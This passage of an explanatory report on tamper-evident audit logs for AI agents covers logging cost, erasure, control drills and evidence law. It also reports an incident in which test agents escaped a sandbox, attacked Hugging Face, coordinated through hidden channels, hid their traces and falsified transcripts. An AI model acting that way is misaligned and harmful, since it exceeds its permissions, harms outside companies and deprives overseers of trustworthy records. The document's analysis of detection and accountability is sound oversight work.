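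| Nguyen and Husain | Identity, configuration and policy checks and a signed log entry, on one laptop | 174 microseconds |
| Rhodes and Kang | Policy decision, signing and sealing, on one machine | 2.7 milliseconds |
| *Auditable Agents* | Text extraction, a trip to a server, risk and policy checks | 8.3 milliseconds |

The same delay can look large or trivial as a percentage, depending on how long the task takes. The 2.7-millisecond delay that Rhodes and Kang measured added 65.9% to a task that took 4.1 milliseconds, but only 4.4% to a batch that took 61.2 milliseconds. A language model call usually takes seconds, so Harrow would not notice any of these delays.

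The records also take little space. A typical run of eight events took 1.1 kilobytes after compression, or about 2 megabytes for a month of Harrow's purchases. Keeping the offers and web pages that the model read could add ten to a hundred times as much. For coding agents, Dai and colleagues' second record took 2.78 times the space of the records it checked, mostly because it kept repeated copies of files.

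Outages and staff time matter more. If large payments must wait for the outside log, Harrow can't buy timber when the log is down. Oswal and Cadeddu accept that tradeoff but warn that the control must then be as reliable as the most critical thing it governs.

### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

Harrow wants to keep its log for years, but the log contains personal data, such as salespeople's phone numbers and the bank details of sole traders. Data protection law in the EU and the UK lets people ask a firm to erase data about them. The firm can refuse in some cases, such as when another law requires it to keep the record, so Harrow can usually keep its invoices for the tax authority. It has a weaker case for keeping the mobile number of a salesman whose offer it turned down years ago. But deleting the number would break the log's hash chain, which would look like tampering.

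*Auditable Agents* acknowledges this conflict but leaves it unsolved. Racioppi's design replaces sensitive values in the log with hashes. For a phone number d, Harrow would generate a long random number s, called a salt, and log only

c = H(s ‖ d)

It keeps s and d in a separate database that allows deletion. While both exist, an auditor can recompute c and confirm that nobody has changed the number. When the salesman asks for erasure, Harrow deletes s and d. The log still verifies because its chain covers only c.

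Without a salt, anyone could recover a phone number from its hash, because a graphics card can hash every possible ten-digit number in under a minute. Each value needs its own salt, or two entries about the same person would have the same hash. Harrow must also delete the salt from its backups, since a hash that someone can still link to a person generally counts as personal data.

Salted hashes don't protect whatever stays in plain text, and a time and a job title may be enough to identify someone. Harrow should therefore avoid recording personal details it doesn't need. When an agent attempts an undefined action, Oswal and Cadeddu's system stores the names of the fields but has no place to store their values.

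If Harrow is dishonest, it could also delete an embarrassing offer and claim that the supplier's salesman had asked it to. To make this harder, Harrow can log each erasure with its date and reason, show the accountant the request first, and suspend deletion of anything in dispute. It should hash amounts and invoice numbers separately from names, so that erasing a name doesn't erase the record of the payment. A supplier who expects a dispute can ask for a copy of the content and its salt before Harrow deletes them, because without the salt it can't prove that its copy matches the log.

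### Drills

Harrow can test the controls by breaking the rules on purpose. The tester uses small payments to an account Harrow owns, and works on a copy of the log in any drill that would damage it. The people who compare the records shouldn't know when a drill is coming. Before each round, the tester gives an outside auditor a hash of the list of planned drills, so nobody can later pass off a real missing payment as a test.

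| Drill | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Omit | Makes a £5 payment and keeps it out of the log | The bank's list shows an unmatched debit |
| Invent | Logs a payment that never happened | The log shows an unmatched entry |
| Alter | Changes an amount and recomputes every later hash | The new hashes don't match the last checkpoint |
| Cut the tail | Deletes the last ten entries that a checkpoint covers | The log is shorter than the checkpoint |
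| Replay an old grant | Submits an approved payment a second time | The payment service refuses it |
| Present two histories | Asks the witnesses to sign two conflicting checkpoints | They refuse the second |
| Revoke a key | Cancels a manager's key, then signs a new payment with it | The payment service refuses the payment but still accepts the manager's earlier signatures as evidence |

The drills for tail-cutting and replay matter because a published system failed both. Nguyen and Husain's log revealed every kind of edit they tried except the deletion of its last entries, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. When they resubmitted transfers that the system had already processed, it stopped 15% of the attempts. Adding a rule against processing a transaction twice raised that to 75%. Some attempts still succeeded because the rule relied on the transaction's number, which some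 models left out. Harrow's tester should also try leaving the number out, and the payment service should refuse any request without one.

The revocation drill should also measure how long the old key keeps working. In Racioppi's design, the system refuses all requests if its revocation list is too old, so the tester should cut the connection to that list and check whether it does. Racioppi also plans to restart components in the middle of an action and treat any missing entry as a defect to fix, however rare.

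### What sixty clean drills show

Suppose the tester hides 60 payments from the log over several months and the accountant finds them all. The accountant might still miss some in future. If the comparison misses a fraction p of omissions, it catches all 60 with probability (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So Harrow can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%, but it can't rule out 4%. When there are no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of drills. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 drills without a miss. If the accountant misses one of the 60, the limit rises to about 7.7%, and Harrow should find the cause, fix it and start a new count.

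The limit applies only to the kind of lie the tester tried. If the 60 drills covered six kinds of lie, with ten drills each, the limit for each kind would be about 26%. The calculation also assumes that each drill is an independent trial drawn from the omissions Harrow cares about. Hiding the same £5 payment 60 times in one afternoon is close to a single trial, and it gives no evidence about a payment from an account the accountant doesn't know exists.

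Rhodes and Kang ran 10,000 trials of each of two kinds of attack, and their validator rejected every one. It was bound to, because the attacks broke hashes or lacked a valid permission, so the trials don't show that it would miss fewer than 0.03% of other attacks. Rhodes and Kang say the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't establish security. An attacker would try something else. One model, for example, got all 35 of its reused sentences past Dai and colleagues' original check. Harrow should therefore hire someone who knows the rules to try to beat them, and add every successful trick to the drills.

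Results can also change when the model changes. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, two of the five models never resisted a hidden instruction, while another resisted 93% of the time. Harrow should repeat any drill that depends on the model's behaviour whenever it changes the model, and the other drills whenever it changes the harness, the payment service or the bank.

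## Using the records after an incident and in court

Drills test controls against lies that somebody planned. After a real incident, nobody knows in advance which records are false, and engineers may be about to wipe the machines that hold them. An investigator can work in this order:

1. Preserve. Copy every record before anyone repairs the machine it is on, hash the copies, and give the hashes to an outsider. Ask other companies to keep their records too, because many delete logs on a schedule.
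2. Identify the writers. For each record, note who wrote it, who could have changed it, and who handed it over. A file that passed through the suspect's hands may have lost something on the way.
3. Reconcile. Start with the records whose writers had no contact.
4. State what remains undecidable, and name the record that would settle it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to exploit flaws in software. They were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but got out through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. They then took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and attacked Hugging Face from there.

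Hugging Face had its own platform logs, which recorded what reached its systems. While fighting off the attack, it also retrieved logs that the agents had left on the Modal machine. Its two public accounts describe this evidence differently. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes analysing "the full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with more detail. In the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says it retrieved only "some of the agent logs" and reconstructed about 17,600 actions from what it could recover.

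The similar counts suggest that "full" meant everything Hugging Face had found, which may be less than everything the agents did, so 17,600 is best read as a minimum. The summary includes no estimate of how much was missing.

OpenAI had its security alerts, Artifactory's storage, and the agents' transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. The agents had used Artifactory as a message board, so its storage contained much of what they told one another.

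OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, and three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the records they received. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected more broadly, some of which were in the first set. The researchers reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

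The outside researchers read records that OpenAI had written, stored and selected, so they could catch a wrong conclusion more easily than a missing file. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the same report on another website, so the two count as one source.

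Outsiders found further records on public services. The agents had stored some of their files in public repositories, and SC Media's sponsored article *Dead drops in public* describes a security firm's copies of 510 of them. Those copies cover less than nine hours of an attack that lasted over four days. According to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*, engineers at the startup Parse and other researchers later collected nearly a million shortened web links the agents had created.

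| Record | Where it came from | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts | OpenAI | Most lack some activity, and none gives a time for each action |
| Agents' message board | OpenAI, copied on 20 July | The agents also communicated elsewhere |
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | They cover only what reached its own systems |
| Agents' logs on the Modal machine | Retrieved by Hugging Face | Only some were recovered |
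| Files and links on public services | Copied by outsiders | They cover only what the agents left in public |

### What matched

The strongest match came on 20 July. While investigating an alert on its own network, OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face's systems among files the agents had stored on another company's service. When it contacted Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says Hugging Face had also found the same outside storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

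This is good evidence because each company had found these details in its own investigation before they compared findings. Later agreement is weaker evidence, because Hugging Face's detailed timeline had been public for a month when OpenAI published its report on 26 August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a similar account of how the two investigations came together, but that account comes from a talk by OpenAI, so it isn't a separate confirmation.

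METR checked OpenAI's two main records against each other. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the dataset captured only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board, because parts of many transcripts were missing. METR also had to reconstruct when each action happened, and it checked its reconstructed times against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.

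Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, whereas METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR's conclusion is probably better founded, because METR had the models' reasoning for about 1,300 runs, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive largely from commands and submissions. However, the models' reasoning may not accurately describe their motives.

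### What stayed uncertain

METR found that agents had tried to hide their traces and had falsified small parts of over 7% of the transcripts, and it couldn't rule out undetected changes. The message board is in further doubt because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, and agents had gained administrator access to a cluster running Artifactory by 19 July. METR thinks a material alteration is unlikely. An earlier copy held outside OpenAI would have shown whether anything written before that copy was later changed.

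The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found no case of deliberate deception but wasn't confident it would have noticed one. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another developer, because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands. A second analysis of OpenAI's transcripts with an unrelated model would help show which findings depend on the model used.

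Hugging Face's statement that the intruders accessed only five customer datasets is also hard to prove. Proving it requires access logs that cover every dataset and that the intruders couldn't change, but OpenAI reports that the agents had administrative access across several of Hugging Face's clusters. The known records better support the finding that the agents reached those five datasets than the claim that they reached no others.

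OpenAI limited the outside review to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The review therefore didn't cover the agents' activity in May or their attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike, partly to assist its lawyers. A company can sometimes withhold work done for its lawyers from an opponent in court, so a litigant should ask for the underlying logs as well as the experts' reports.

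### Who could have known sooner

OpenAI had records of warning signs before the attack, but the people who read them didn't grasp their importance. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the server offline and preserved its storage, then resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

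On 10 September, OpenAI told the Australian government that OpenAI agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, 84 days earlier, on 18 June. Hugging Face, by contrast, had disclosed the break-in to its own systems within three days of the attack's end.

The portal's operator could in principle have known first, from its access log. The log would typically show where a request came from and what was requested, but it may not show that the visitor was an AI agent, or whose agent it was. OpenAI was better placed to link the visit to its agents, because it could search their transcripts and its records of outgoing traffic. If it had searched them for unauthorised internet access from late May onwards, it might have found the Medicare visit within days. That depends on whether it had kept the right records and whether the agent came from the environment it was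 watching.

A third company's records exposed a similar case two days later. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used a web-scanning service's records to find attempts to hack a different site from the Medicare portal, that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. The attempts took place on 20 and 21 June, and the findings were published about three months later, on 23 September. According to DT Next, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents targeted the site, and it expects to spend months reviewing incidents and notifying others.

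### Horizon and the missing money

Courts face a harder version of this problem when one side owns the records and the other side is on trial. In Britain, the Post Office relied for years on records from Horizon, an accounting system that it introduced in its branches from 1999. Fujitsu supplied and ran the system. Subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran the branches, entered their sales and counted their cash. Horizon worked out how much cash there should be, and the Post Office calculated

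shortfall = cash expected by Horizon − cash counted

Under the standard contract, subpostmasters had to repay losses caused by their own carelessness or error. In practice, the Post Office demanded repayment of shortfalls without first showing what had caused them. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon, most of which the Post Office itself brought.

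A cash shortfall proves that money is missing only if Horizon calculated the expected amount correctly. In 2015 a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, moved £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. Because of a bug, Horizon recorded its arrival four times. The smaller branch's accounts then showed £24,000 too much, so an honest count of its cash would come up short by that amount.

Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, tried to argue in court that his losses were of this kind. He had no lawyer at the trial and no expert to examine Horizon. In 2007 the judge ordered him to pay about £26,000, and the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

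Fujitsu's staff could also insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts remotely, without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, they could insert a transaction that looked as though it came from the branch. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible. The log of Fujitsu's privileged access was little help, because from 2009 to 2015 it recorded when someone logged on and off but not what they changed.

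Horizon also had an archive with checksums, which could reveal changes made to transactions after they were stored. But if a bug or an engineer created a wrong entry before it reached the archive, the entry would still have a valid checksum. The people who vouched for the system often worked for Fujitsu, the company that ran it. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence of Horizon's reliability without telling the courts about bugs he knew of.

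In December 2019, after 555 claimants had sued the Post Office, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu could alter accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

### The presumption that the computer worked

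Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule just as the Post Office was installing Horizon. The Law Commission had advised that the rule was too hard to satisfy for complex systems and served little purpose. Courts went back to a common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

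To rebut the presumption, the defence first needs some evidence of a fault. If that evidence raises a real doubt, the prosecution has to prove that the record is reliable. For a subpostmaster, much of the evidence was in Fujitsu's list of known errors, which the Post Office at first resisted disclosing even in the case that ended in 2019. The presumption works tolerably for a clock or a speedometer, which an outsider can test, but badly for a system that only the accuser and its supplier can examine.

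Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming the presumption that computers work correctly. It wanted to separate records produced by complex software from routine digital material such as text messages and photographs. The presumption still applied in criminal cases at the start of 2026, so anyone preparing a case now should check whether Parliament has since changed it. A useful reform would make the party relying on a system disclose the system's known faults, the record of who could change its data, and any independent tests, before the other side has to show that anything went wrong.

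### Certificates for machine records in the United States

In American federal courts, a party that offers a computer record must first produce enough evidence that the record is what the party claims. Since December 2017, a written certificate has usually been enough. Under Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person certifies that the system that produced the record gives accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, and the person certifying a copy usually compares its hash with that of the original. The party offering the record must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. As with a qualified electronic signature, the certificate makes a record easier to use, but the other side can still dispute what the record proves.

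Neither Rule 902(13) nor Rule 902(14) requires the person who signs the certificate to be independent of the operator. Suppose a supplier sues the operator whose harness left the £900 payment out of the log. The operator's engineer could certify under Rule 902(13) that the logging system is accurate, and under Rule 902(14) that the court has an exact copy of the log. The second certificate would be true even though the log omits the payment. The supplier's lawyer could challenge the first certificate, but would need the bank's records to do it well.

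The proposed Rule 707 covers a machine's conclusions when they are presented without an expert to question. If the same conclusion from a human witness would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, the machine's output would have to meet it too. The party offering the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the case. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

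The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. It can't take effect before December 2027, even if it passes every later stage. It would probably apply if someone offered an AI model's classification of 70,000 messages as evidence without an expert. It would be less relevant to a plain list of an agent's tool calls, because the list records events and contains no conclusions. To judge that list, a court would still rely mostly on the certificate and on any evidence the other side found against it.

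### What European law makes operators record

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring or credit scoring. This requirement probably wouldn't apply to Harrow's purchasing agent, because buying timber isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The Act lists the fields that an entry must contain only for certain systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Logs from these systems must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

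Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months would have covered the 84 days between the Medicare access and OpenAI's report, but would be far too short for a dispute like Castleton's, which took years to reach judgment.

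None of the three articles requires a record that the operator doesn't write. A deployer could comply while writing every entry itself and keeping the only copy. The articles also don't require hash chains, outside checkpoints or witnesses. Authorities can ask a provider for its logs under another article, but they would get the provider's account of events without a second one to compare it with.

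If the provider hosts the model and a different company, the deployer, runs the harness, each may have logs under its own control, and an investigator could compare them. The logs won't have a second, separate writer if one company does both, or if the provider just stores whatever the deployer's software sends.

The National Law Review reported that the postponed duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

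Two standards are meant to supply more of the technical detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and national standards bodies received a draft for voting in 2025. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once a European standard is final and the European Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An international standard doesn't have that effect unless the EU adopts it as a European one. Following either standard is voluntary, so neither could oblige a bank, a cloud company or a model provider to keep a separate record of what somebody else's agent did.
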